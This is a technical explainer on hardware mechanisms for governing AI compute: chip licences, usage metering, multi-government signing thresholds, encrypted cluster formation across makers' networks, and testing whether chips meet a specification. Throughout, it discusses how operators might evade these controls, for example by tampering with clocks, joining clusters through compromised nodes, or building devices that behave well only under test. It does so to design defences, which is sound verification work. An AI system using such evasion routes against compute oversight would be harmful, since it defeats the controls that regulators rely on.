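The chip could instead generate a random number and accept only a licence that contains it. This requires no permanent record, but data must leave the building for every renewal. Petrie's design with thousands of blocks would send out about 10 kB of random numbers, which could worry the operator of an isolated data center. A single secure processor would send only one 16-byte number. With numbered licences, the authority could use the device IDs it already has and deliver renewals through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.

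### Measuring the time

Petrie's firmware design measures use in clock cycles, which every AI chip can count. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days of continuous work at 2 GHz. But a cycle counter doesn't advance while the chip is off, so an owner could save up unused cycles and use them later under outdated rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this.

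A real-time clock avoids the problem but needs power at all times. An attacker might also slow it by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. The two measurements can check each other, because a chip can't complete its cycles faster than its top speed allows:

minimum time elapsed = cycles completed ÷ top clock speed

If a 2 GHz accelerator has completed 1.56 × 10¹⁶ cycles, at least 90 days have passed. A clock that shows only 60 days have passed must be wrong. This check is weaker for a chip that spends much of its time idle.

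Each new licence could include a signed timestamp. The secure processor should use it only to move its clock forward, because a licence that took a week to arrive contains a timestamp that is a week old.

Usage records also have to survive a power cut. Flash memory can store them, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues propose saving the count at regular intervals, such as hourly, and using a capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails.

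### How long should a licence last?

If an operator installs a three-month licence on 1 January and the authorities approve a stricter rule on 2 January, the operator can ignore the new rule until the licence expires on 1 April. In that time, 100 Vera Rubin racks at full speed could perform nearly 10²⁷ operations, ten times the limit in the training example.

| Licence length | Longest delay for a new rule | Renewals per accelerator in five years | Licences per year for 100,000 accelerators |
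|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1,826 | 36.5 million |
| 1 week | 1 week | 261 | 5.2 million |
| 1 month | 1 month | 60 | 1.2 million |
| 3 months | 3 months | 20 | 400,000 |

Software can do most of this work, but a short licence also leaves operators little time to fix a problem, which is the greater burden. If the licensing authority's computers fail for two days, accelerators on daily licences stop, while most of those on three-month licences keep running. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends that licences last for days or longer, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or by physically carrying storage devices.

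Operators could renew early to give themselves more time. Replacing a three-month licence every two months would leave a month in reserve, but would require six renewals a year instead of four.

The best licence length may also change over time. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the first firmware versions, which are more likely to contain bugs, and longer periods once the firmware is stable. Authorities could shorten the period again in an emergency, but the change wouldn't affect an uncooperative operator until its existing licence expired.

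### Three signatures out of five

With k-of-n approval of updates, for example, five governments might each have a signing key, and any three could approve an update. The secure processor stores the five matching public keys. It hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against the hash, and accepts the update once it has valid signatures from three different governments.

| Event | Effect |
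|---|---|
| Two governments refuse to sign | The other three can approve an update if they all agree |
| Three refuse | Updates stop until one of them changes its mind |
| Two disappear or lose their keys | Each remaining government has a veto |
| Three lose their keys for good | Nobody can ever approve another update |
| An attacker steals two keys | The attacker needs one more signature |
| An attacker steals three | The attacker can install any firmware |

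If an update requires k of n signatures, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but when three of five signatures are required, two refusals still leave three possible signers, enough to approve the update.

Governments should keep encrypted backups of their keys in several places. An update can also change the list of signers, so the remaining governments should replace a lost key while they still have enough signatures to do so.

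Major states may not accept a 3-of-5 rule. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could slow a type of chip used mainly by one rival, so they expect powerful states to demand a veto. Their basic proposal requires every approver to sign a rule change. This protects each state from the others but also lets any of them block an urgent security fix.

Refusal is more dangerous if the current firmware expires. A government that had found a way around the restrictions on its own accelerators could refuse to sign and let everyone else's shut down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore allow fewer approvers, perhaps a majority, to extend the existing version without changing it. If an extension needs m of n signatures, n − m + 1 refusals would shut the system down. With five governments, that means three refusals if m is 3, four if m is 2 and all five if m is 1.

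If only two of five governments have to sign an extension, three could approve a stricter update while the other two extend the old version for their own data centers. Requiring three signatures for both makes this harder, because at least one government would have to sign both documents. The two groups must overlap whenever the two thresholds add up to more than the number of governments. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's key in a secure device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

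The same governments could use a different threshold for individual licences. If a licence from any one of them is enough, an operator loses access only when all of them refuse. That protects users from political pressure, but one friendly government could keep a rule-breaker's accelerators running.

None of this is ready to use. In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of multi-party control over training runs and listed how to handle unresponsive signers as an open question.

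### A minimum that nobody can revoke

Some of these risks would be smaller if an expired licence didn't stop all work. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset that remains available whatever the signers do, and compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could allow any computation on a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, and could permanently allow approved workloads, such as running a model that authorities have already found safe.

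A guaranteed minimum amount of computation would make it easier for states to accept a system without individual vetoes, since a state that lost a vote could still run many of its existing services. A higher minimum would give states more protection but weaken the authorities' control. Better algorithms could also make a once harmless amount of computation dangerous.

The guarantee is only credible if no update can change it, so nobody can force a repair either. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 accelerators, and someone finds a way to make a large cluster look like many small ones. Honest owners might install a fix, but an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw could refuse it, let the licence expire, and keep exploiting the flaw until the hardware went out of use.

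A simple minimum is less likely to contain such a flaw, because a fixed speed limit in hardware needs much less code than a program that recognises approved models or measures cluster size. It would protect users more crudely, but it is the better choice for an early specification. Aarne and Petrie expect a full baseline ruleset to be very difficult to implement in the first versions.

### What should happen when something fails?

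For a device that only verifies, the safest response to most failures is to stop signing certificates. The accelerator can keep working while an inspector investigates. The choice is harder for an enforcing device, because stopping the accelerator may hurt an innocent user, but a dishonest user may benefit if it keeps running.

| Failure | Risk of stopping | Risk of continuing | Reasonable default |
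|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the licensing authority | A network fault interrupts legitimate services | The owner avoids new rules by staying offline | Continue until the licence expires, then fall back to the minimum |
| No contact between secure processor and accelerator | A brief electrical fault ruins a training run | The owner cuts the connection to escape control | Block network traffic at once and halt after a short period for retries |
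| Dead battery | Chips in storage become unusable | Someone opens the enclosure undetected | Erase the keys before power runs out and require an inspection |
| Tamper alarm, possibly false | A faulty sensor stops an honest user | An attacker reaches the keys or disables the controls | Erase the keys and halt, without destroying the chip |
| Wrong clock | A fast clock ends a licence early | A slow clock keeps an expired licence valid | Allow small errors; otherwise require a new licence |

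The defaults for lost contact differ because a licence already limits how long an accelerator can run without the outside authority, but nothing else limits the accelerator if the secure processor stops responding. Stopping an accelerator would be most harmful where it supports a critical service. Aarne and Petrie suggest distinguishing chips used for research from those used to run finished models, so the specification could set a more generous minimum for chips that run finished models.

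The system needs advance warning of battery failure. O'Gara and colleagues describe a large battery outside the secure enclosure and a smaller one inside. If someone removes the outer battery, the inner one provides enough time for normal maintenance before the tamper response is triggered. A capacitor could supply the final burst of power if both batteries run down.

An enclosure can also protect its keys without a battery if the secure processor derives them from the enclosure's electrical properties. Opening the enclosure would change those properties and make the keys unrecoverable. But deriving a key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine this method with active sensors.

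False alarms matter more as clusters grow. If each enclosure held one accelerator and had one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have about 160 false alarms a year, or one every two to three days. Meta's Llama 3 run on the same number of accelerators averaged almost nine interruptions a day, so false alarms that each caused a temporary halt would add only about 5% to that rate. If each false alarm destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose 160 working chips a year.

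Permanently destroying the accelerator makes sense only against an owner who no longer cares about getting caught. Erasing the keys may not stop such an owner, because the accelerator might still work without them. In other cases, halting and inspecting the device should be enough.

The response to a wrong clock should depend on the size of the error. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses less than three minutes in 90 days, so a difference of several hours suggests a fault or an attack. O'Gara and colleagues mention deleting the keys when a clock's sensors detect an anomaly. Petrie's firmware paper describes a milder response to inconsistent usage meters: cancelling the rest of the current licence. That suits clocks too, because an honest operator could request another licence, and repeated requests from the same device would give the authority a reason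 to inspect it.

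## How would chips from different makers work together in one cluster?

A secure processor can check its own accelerator, but a frontier training run uses thousands of accelerators. Suppose a developer spreads a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit in the training example, evenly over 30,000 accelerators. Each performs 10²² operations, which would take an H100 about two months at its top 8-bit speed. An accelerator used to serve customers for those two months could report the same total, and both accelerators would have spent most of their time multiplying matrices.

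Adding up the reports gives a correct total only if the verifier has all of them, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could leave some out. No single component can identify everything that is missing, because a host CPU can detect only the connections inside its own server, and NICs and switches can detect only their immediate neighbors. The secure processors therefore have to establish together which devices belong to the cluster, and if the parts come from several makers, they need a common way to do it.

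### Forming a cluster with four nodes

Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol called encrypted cluster formation, in which a device belongs to the cluster only if it has the right keys. For example, a cluster might have four nodes, each with a secure processor that controls an Interlock. Nodes A and B have accelerators from one maker, and C and D have another maker's.

1. The operator declares the network. A will send data to B and C, B and C will both send to D, and D will send back to A. Each node has a unique device ID.
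2. Each secure processor finds its own recipients in this declaration. For A, these are B and C.
3. It looks up their public keys. In one version of the protocol, it asks an outside governance system, which returns the keys and a signed approval that can limit bandwidth or time. In the other, it uses a table stored locally and asks nobody.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
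5. It encrypts the session key separately for each recipient. A does this twice, once with B's public key and once with C's.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys. They can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the keys they accept into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

| Node | Sends to | Session keys it holds | Traffic an attacker inside it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
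| A | B and C | A, D | Everything sent by A or D |
| B | D | B, A | Everything sent by B or A |
| C | D | C, A | Everything sent by C or A |
| D | A | D, B, C | Everything sent by D, B or C |

The two versions of step 3 suit different agreements. With outside approval, an authority learns about every cluster before it starts and can limit its size. The local table keeps the cluster private and may be enough for a device that only verifies. The other steps are the same, so one specification could support both.

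The protocol uses one key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients. A can encrypt its data once for both B and C, whereas with a separate key for each pair, it would have to encrypt the data once for each recipient. Having only one sender per key also makes it easier to use AES-GCM safely, because AES-GCM becomes insecure if two messages are encrypted with the same key and starting value.

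The disadvantage is that an attacker who takes over recipient B gets A's key, and could use it to read what A sends to C or to send C forged data in A's name. If every node sends to every other, each one holds all the keys, and a single compromised node exposes the whole cluster.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its recent messages with its private key. C would then detect that A had never sent the forged data. But C might already have used that data, and the signature wouldn't stop the attacker from reading A's traffic. The check must also allow for packets lost in transit, or ordinary network faults would look like forgeries.

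A compromised node could also connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a developer could train copies of a model in two clusters and use a few compromised devices to pass averaged gradients between them. Gradients are the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, they take up 2 TB, which one 100 GB/s connection could carry in 20 seconds. An authority that approves clusters can refuse a device ID that already belongs to another cluster, but the secure enclosure is still necessary because this check doesn't help if the device has a hidden cable.

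### What the existing networks provide

Accelerators already communicate over networks that have their own security features. NVLink, UALink and Google's inter-chip interconnect (ICI) join accelerators into a tightly connected group. UALink is an open standard, while Nvidia and Google control the other two. Ultra Ethernet, also an open standard, mainly connects servers and racks across a data center.

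| Network | What it connects | Protection | Where a common protocol could attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Up to 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack | Encryption since Blackwell | The edge of the rack, unless Nvidia provides access |
| UALink | Up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod | Optional encryption, with a further option to detect changes | The component that sets up the keys |
| Ultra Ethernet | Servers and racks, potentially with millions of endpoints | Optional encryption and authentication | The manager that admits members and distributes keys |
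| Google's ICI | Thousands of TPUs in a pod | Little public information | The edge of the pod, unless Google provides access |

NVLink's protection has improved quickly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the confidential mode for eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) left NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs, and Vera Rubin encrypts it across a full rack.

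Outsiders still have few ways to examine NVLink. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user couldn't find public documentation of the encryption. In another thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a reply confirms that a physical attacker could expose unencrypted NVLink data, but adds that equipment to decode the proprietary protocol may be hard to get. An inspector would have the same difficulty. Nvidia has licensed NVLink to some other chip designers through its NVLink Fusion programme, but still decides who gets access and on what terms.

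UALink is more open, and its backers include AMD, AWS, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. But according to *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025), a TEE controlled by the cloud customer configures the encryption, so a developer could leave it off, as with other confidential computing. A governance profile would have to make the secure processor configure the encryption instead, and require both encryption and the detection of changes.

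Ultra Ethernet comes closest to Petrie and Aarne's protocol. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes "secure domains", groups of endpoints that share a secret key. A manager distributes the key, changes it, and adds or removes members. The manager's role is almost the same as that of the governance system in step 3. A profile could require the manager to admit only devices with a signed approval, and each endpoint to reject a manager that doesn't follow this rule.

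However, Ultra Ethernet's shared key offers less protection against a compromised node. In the mode for distributed computing, each sender derives its own key from the shared one, so any member could derive the keys of all the others. In the four-node example, an attacker inside B could read traffic from C and D as well as from A. The profile should keep the shared key inside the secure processors and require a separate domain for each job.

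Devices must also change keys often. Hoefler and colleagues limit each key to between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the security assumptions. With 4 KB packets, a 100 GB/s connection would reach the lower limit in under six seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. An outside authority can't approve every change at that rate, so it should approve the list of members and let the devices derive new keys automatically, which Ultra Ethernet already allows.

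The necessary changes would mostly be in the network interface card (NIC), because Ultra Ethernet's switches don't need to handle its security layer, according to Rambus, which sells security designs to chipmakers. ABI Research lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel as members of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, although Nvidia also sells a competing network, InfiniBand. The licence for the consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) allows copying but not distributing modified versions, so a governance profile would have to be a separate document that refers to the specification.

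### When the common protocol has to stop at the edge

If the secure processor cannot access a proprietary network, the specification can treat everything on that network, such as a rack of accelerators, as one node. The rack's NICs would run the common protocol, and the maker's own security would protect the traffic inside. This also means far fewer keys to exchange. If 100,000 accelerators all had to communicate directly with one another, they would need to send about 10 billion encrypted session keys. Grouping them into racks of 72 would reduce that to about 1.9 million.

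The verifier would then have to rely on the maker, or on a secure enclosure, for everything inside the rack. As explained earlier, a Vera Rubin rack would take two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations by itself, so a large run has to send data outside the rack. But by Google's 2025 figures, a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs can perform up to 4.25 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in 27 days, using another network only for training data and the finished model.

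So a check at the pod's edge isn't enough to apply this limit to TPUs. Google would have to report from inside the pod or let the secure processors control ICI's connections. In the torus designs Google has published, each TPU links directly to its neighbors and passes on data meant for chips farther away. A common protocol would need to encrypt data from sender to recipient, because otherwise every TPU along the route could read it.

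### Switches that do part of the calculation

Many switches now process data as well as forward it. During training, accelerators regularly have to add up their gradients and share the total, an operation called all-reduce. In a common method that uses only the accelerators, each of n accelerators sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients, which is almost twice the size for 72 accelerators. If the switch does the addition, each accelerator sends its gradients once and receives the total. NVIDIA's NVLink switches have this feature, which NVIDIA calls SHARP.

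A switch that adds gradients has to decrypt them first, because adding two AES-encrypted values doesn't give the encrypted sum. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make each such switch a full member of the cluster. It would decrypt the incoming gradients, add them, and encrypt the result with its own session key. It would also have to combine the operation logs that came with the data, or the record of how the total was computed would be lost.

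UALink 2.0, released in April 2026, takes a similar approach. *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up* (Shukla, 2026) explains that switches join the trusted system when they take part in these calculations. The standard defines how to authenticate them and derive their keys. Data that a switch only forwards stays encrypted. This rule would also suit a governance specification because it limits what a compromised switch can read.

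There is little practical experience with UALink. Version 2.0 came out well before any hardware based on the first version had reached the market, according to the Techstrong article *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects*. In March 2026, Synopsys introduced what *Securing UALink in AI clusters with UALinkSec-compliant IP* (Dingee, 2026) calls the first security module to comply with the UALink specification. Chipmakers can now put that module into their designs.

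Nvidia's products show that encryption can slow down AI chips considerably if it doesn't work with switch functions. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, confidential computing reduced the throughput of a large Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs by 1% to 7.5%. According to a machine-written article on gentic.news, a customer measured a 61% slowdown with the same model, because Blackwell's confidential mode doesn't support NVLink multicast, in which the switch copies data to several GPUs. Much of the difference may be because Nvidia ran its comparison without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up such exchanges. The 61% figure is weak evidence, since it comes secondhand from one customer's bug report. Still, a specification that requires encryption should also require tests with the switch features that developers normally use.

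The specification could let a switch perform calculations on data only if it has joined the cluster with its own secure processor. Other switches could forward encrypted data but not read it. This would bring switch makers into the standard and give inspectors more devices to examine. A developer with older switches would have up to twice as much gradient traffic.

### Whose keys and evidence count?

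In step 3, A needs C's public key, but C comes from another maker. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that many chip companies have created their own ways to prove a device is genuine. Nvidia, for example, runs an attestation service that compares a GPU's evidence with a list of approved values. If every maker kept its own registry, a cluster with parts from five makers would have to trust all five makers, any of which could add a false device.

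Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of keys, so that outsiders can check whether the tables agree. A secure processor could then accept a device only if its key appears in the maker's table and in those of, say, two governments. The drawback is that inspectors would have to be present when a chip gets its key, or register it at installation. A government could also keep a rival's new chips out of use by refusing to list them, so the rules would need a deadline for listing chips and a way to appeal.

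The tables needn't be large. A million post-quantum keys of 1,568 bytes each, the size used by the strongest version of ML-KEM, would take up about 1.6 GB. If the table held only a 32-byte hash of each key and the devices supplied the full keys, it would take up 32 MB.

Differences between makers' evidence formats are a harder problem. The secure processor could translate each maker's evidence into a common set of claims and attach the original for inspectors. With five makers and four governments, this would require five translators instead of twenty, one for each pairing of maker and government. But someone would have to write and audit a new translator whenever a maker changed its format, and a mistake could make bad firmware look approved.

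Translation also can't supply data that a chip doesn't provide. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables performance counters in its full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Another maker might leave them on. The label for the report type would therefore also have to show whether a figure comes from a protected counter or from an estimate based on power use.

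### How can devices agree on a version without weakening security?

Ultra Ethernet endpoints can offer several feature profiles and settle on the one with the most features in common. This is sensible for performance features but would be dangerous for security. SPDM's signed opening messages prevent an attacker from forcing two modern devices to use an old algorithm, but they don't help if one device really is old or its owner has deliberately kept it out of date.

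One key per sender makes this worse. Suppose B supports a new encryption method but C supports only an old one. A uses the same key and method for every recipient, so it has to use the old method for everything it sends, including data for B.

A better rule is to put a minimum security level in the signed approval for the cluster. Devices could negotiate a higher level, but any device that couldn't meet the minimum wouldn't be allowed to join. Authorities could raise the minimum when someone found a flaw, and the secure processors would then reject any approval with a lower one. Raising the minimum could exclude older equipment. If 50 racks in a cluster of 1,000 couldn't be updated to meet it, the developer would lose 5% of its computing power until it replaced those racks or moved them to a separate cluster.

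### Older chips and replacement parts

Some accelerators will have no suitable interface. Petrie and Aarne estimate that old chips take around three or four years to drop out of frontier work, so a rule that excluded them immediately would be expensive. The alternative is to place them behind an Interlock in the NIC and count them as if they ran at top speed whenever they were on.

Assuming that chips always run at top speed is simple but penalizes honest owners. A thousand H100s would be counted as performing 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, or 15% of the 10²⁶ limit. If they ran at 40% of top speed, the true figure would be 6%. An owner who wanted a lower count would have to provide better evidence or replace the chips. The NIC could also lack the hardware to encrypt all its traffic. O'Gara and colleagues mention occasional random authentication challenges as a fallback, although these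 would be less secure.

Repairs also complicate a cluster defined by device IDs, because each replacement part has a new ID. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question, especially for a "fixed set", in which each chip may communicate only with a group chosen in advance. Their alternative, an adjustable cap, limits how many chips can be connected without fixing which ones.

Combining the two could work. The authority would approve a list that includes spares and set a maximum number of devices that can be active at once. For 16,000 accelerators with 2% spares, the list would have 16,320 entries and the maximum would stay at 16,000. The operator could then replace a broken chip without waiting for several governments to sign a new approval.

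The secure processors would still have to change some keys. If the operator replaces B, A needs a new session key, because B had the old one. C and D can keep theirs, since neither sent anything to B. In a cluster where every node sends data to every other node, all the remaining nodes would need new keys. Ultra Ethernet lets receivers hold more than one key at a time, so the change needn't interrupt a training run.

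Removed chips need as much attention as their replacements, because an owner could report a working accelerator as broken and use it elsewhere. The rule could require the owner to store removed chips under seal until an inspector confirms that they are unusable or registers them again. This would delay repairs and returns to the manufacturer and require more frequent inspections.

### Do real clusters mix makers?

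Tightly connected groups of accelerators generally don't mix chips from different makers. Kalyanasundharam describes UALink as a network for "homogeneous accelerated computing devices", even though many companies can build products for it. Slides from Broadcom (2026) also describe a group of accelerators on one local network as "homogeneous". Using one type of chip makes sense because accelerators that train a model together have to wait for the slowest one at each step, and developers would otherwise have to tune their software for every type of chip.

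Other parts of a cluster vary more. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data centers use network equipment from different suppliers, with different management tools. Amazon, for example, puts its own NICs into racks of Nvidia accelerators. The most immediate need is therefore for accelerators to work with other companies' NICs and switches, and there is much less need for them to work with other brands of accelerator.

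A verifier also has to compare clusters that never connect to each other. One developer may use Nvidia GPUs while another uses TPUs, and some use several kinds of chip. Anthropic has said that it uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. If a developer performs 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a Trainium cluster, then moves the model to a TPU cluster and performs another 5 × 10²⁵ there, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, even though each cluster stays below 10²⁶.

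To catch this, the TPU cluster must recognize the imported model and add the earlier operation count to its own. For this, the two clusters need the same units, a key registry that both accept, and a signed receipt that ties the count to a hash of the model, but they don't need a common network. A specification should cover those parts first. A protocol for mixing accelerators within one training run can wait until developers want to do it.

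## How could anyone check that a product meets the specification?

A signed receipt for a training run is only as reliable as the devices that produced it. If a chipmaker claims that its accelerator and secure processor meet the specification, a rival government would want to know whether the devices follow the protocol, whether they resist attack, and whether the chips in the data center match the design its experts reviewed. A product could pass one of these checks and fail the others.

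| What the tests must show | Suitable tests | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The product follows the protocol | Known workloads and deliberately invalid messages | The product may behave differently when nobody is testing it |
| It resists attack | Code review, mathematical proof and attempts to break in | The testers may miss a flaw |
| The chip matches the audited design | Factory oversight and microscope scans of random samples | The audited design may itself contain a flaw |

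### Testing the protocol

A conformance test gives a device an input for which the specification defines the correct response. To test the operation count, an inspector could have the accelerator multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices 1,000 times. Under the counting rule based on matrix dimensions, the report should show 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. The inspector could then replace half the values with zeros, which shouldn't change the count.

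Invalid inputs are just as important:

| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Replay yesterday's operation count | The secure processor rejects it |
| Offer an update with two signatures when the rule requires three | The old version stays in place |
| Install the same licence twice | The second attempt fails |
| Disconnect the secure processor | Network traffic stops, and the accelerator halts after the time allowed for retries |
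| Request to join a cluster below its minimum security level | The other devices refuse |

Once someone has written such tests, any laboratory can repeat them cheaply. DMTF already publishes open-source software that checks how devices answer SPDM requests.

A device could detect a standard test and meet the specification only while the test lasts. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed official tests. Inspectors should therefore also test devices already installed in data centers, using workloads they choose at random.

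The maker's published figures need checking too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that an untrusted designer might misstate a chip's performance. If the stated top speed were too low, the plan to count older chips as if they always ran at that speed could underestimate their computing. Inspectors could roughly check the figures by comparing the chip with one they already know.

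### What existing certificates cover

Several schemes already test the security of hardware or firmware, but none of them checks whether an accelerator counts operations correctly.

| Scheme | What it examines | Typical time | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Encryption, key handling and physical protection of a cryptographic module | Laboratory testing, then often months of government review | The truth of the data that the module signs |
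| Common Criteria | The security claims that a product's maker lists, to a chosen depth | Several months to more than a year | Anything outside those claims |
| PSA Certified | The root of trust in chips for connected devices, from a questionnaire at Level 1 to physical attacks at Level 3 | About a month of laboratory work at Level 2 | The rest of the product |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | The firmware of data-center devices, including its source code | Depends on the amount of code and the depth of review | Whether the silicon matches its design |

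OCP's programme would fit the interface well because its reviewers publish a hash of the firmware they examined. A verifier could compare that hash with the one in a device's attestation. Common Criteria has protection profiles, which are shared lists of security requirements for one type of product, and governments could write one for secure processors. About 30 countries recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates, at least at the lower levels, but China isn't among them.

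FIPS 140-3 is an American standard, and the United States and Canada run its certification programme jointly. Its four levels range from basic requirements to protection against physical and environmental attacks. Independent laboratories test products and send their reports to the two governments for review. One Intel networking module spent at least 341 days on the government's list, including 250 days waiting for the review to start, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*.

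A review as long as Intel's is too slow for a secure processor that must be updated every three months, because at least three updates would come out during the review. NIST (2025) lets a product carry the FIPS label only while it uses the validated version of the module, and states that nobody has tested its reliability. Designers could avoid much of this problem by keeping the cryptographic module separate from the code that counts operations and applies the rules, so that most updates wouldn't affect the certified part.

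### How many devices have the top rating?

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, Level 4. IBM and Private Machines made them. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

That count is now out of date. Certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* notes that new US government purchases require the newer version. NIST's *Certificate #4553* (2023), for a Level 4 version of IBM's 4769 card, had the same end date. A buyer can no longer treat that certificate as current, even though the hardware is no weaker than before.

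Vendors have submitted replacements for certification. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 shows two versions of IBM's newer 4770 card under review but doesn't give their security levels. Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 was waiting for review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2*. It may since have passed, dropped out or become one of the nine unnamed modules on the November list. The number of devices with a current Level 4 certificate is therefore unclear, but it is probably still small.

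None of these products encloses an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt the technology, but the enclosure would have to let out the accelerator's heat without giving an attacker a way in.

### Does the chip match the design?

Attestation can't show that a product meets the specification, because a hidden change to a chip's circuits can leave the hash of its firmware unchanged. Baker and colleagues add that malicious firmware might hide its own changes when it measures itself.

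The most direct check destroys the chip. A laboratory removes its layers one by one and scans each with an electron microscope. The laboratory must then confirm that the scan matches the claimed layout and that the layout implements the circuit the auditors reviewed. The chip industry has tools for both steps, which it uses to investigate failures and intellectual-property disputes. But Baker and colleagues say that matching a scan to the original design code is still an open research problem.

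A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, the laboratory could expose a different layer on each of 100 copies and scan them all at once, but this would use up 100 chips. Scanning only the secure processor would be much quicker. If that processor is part of a larger chip, however, the laboratory must also trace its connections, because an approved security block could be a decoy that controls nothing. This is a good reason to put the secure processor on its own small chip.

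Since scanning destroys chips, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a batch of 1,000 chips contains 10 altered ones. The chance that the first chip they pick is sound is 990/1,000, the chance that the second is also sound is 989/999, and so on. For n inspected chips, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (990/1,000 × 989/999 × … × (991 − n)/(1,001 − n))

| Chips inspected | Chance of finding at least one altered chip |
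|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 300 | 97% |

Inspectors would have to destroy almost a third of the batch to be 97% sure of finding at least one of 10 altered chips. Sampling works much better against large-scale tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in every 1,000, which gives a 63% chance of catching an attacker who has altered 1,000 devices and a 99% chance if the attacker has altered 4,600. (Their footnote mistakenly describes the 63% figure as the chance that the sample contains no altered device.)

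These figures assume that a scan always reveals the change. If it does so only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%.

Whether this is enough depends on what the attacker wants. Secretly exceeding a limit on training would take many altered accelerators, but Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one. They would therefore add safeguards during production. Someone other than the manufacturer would run automated tests on every secure processor, representatives of rival blocs would watch the factory, and customers would receive devices at random so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

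### What if nobody trusts the supplier?

An open design lets every government look for flaws, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are a starting point. But publishing a design doesn't remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness.

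Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details confidential, because full openness could help a cheating state find ways around the checks. Aarne and Petrie reply that secrecy would achieve little, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway. Their argument is stronger for the interface specification, because companies must be able to read it to build products. Inspectors can still keep their choice of test workloads and the timing of their visits secret.

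FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips, offer another defense because the owner can choose among several circuit layouts that do the same job. A saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which part of the chip would later handle the signing key, for example. Inspectors would still have to check the blank chip and the software that loads the circuit.

Rival blocs could also each supply a secure processor. The device would run the same checks on all of them and compare the results.

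| Arrangement | Compromised processors needed to approve a false report | Compromised processors needed to block a true report |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three with a majority vote | 2 | 2 |

Two processors, one from each bloc, protect against false reports, but either bloc could use its own to shut down the other's accelerators. A majority vote among three processors solves this only if both blocs accept a third supplier, since otherwise one bloc would make two of the three. The circuit that compares the results also needs protection, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think doubling the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost wouldn't rule out the idea.

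The interface would have to support this arrangement from the start. The accelerator must send every processor the same data, and the specification must define rounding and timestamps so precisely that processors following it produce identical reports. Even then, if the accelerator sends all three the same false count, their reports will match but be wrong.

### Is tamper evidence enough for a treaty?

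Ansari argues that chips could be checked through inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state's laboratories could alter the circuits of individual chips, but doing this to thousands would cost too much. Ansari considers sabotage of a whole production run the more serious threat. Random scans suit that threat well because, if every chip contains the same change, inspecting one may be enough to detect it.

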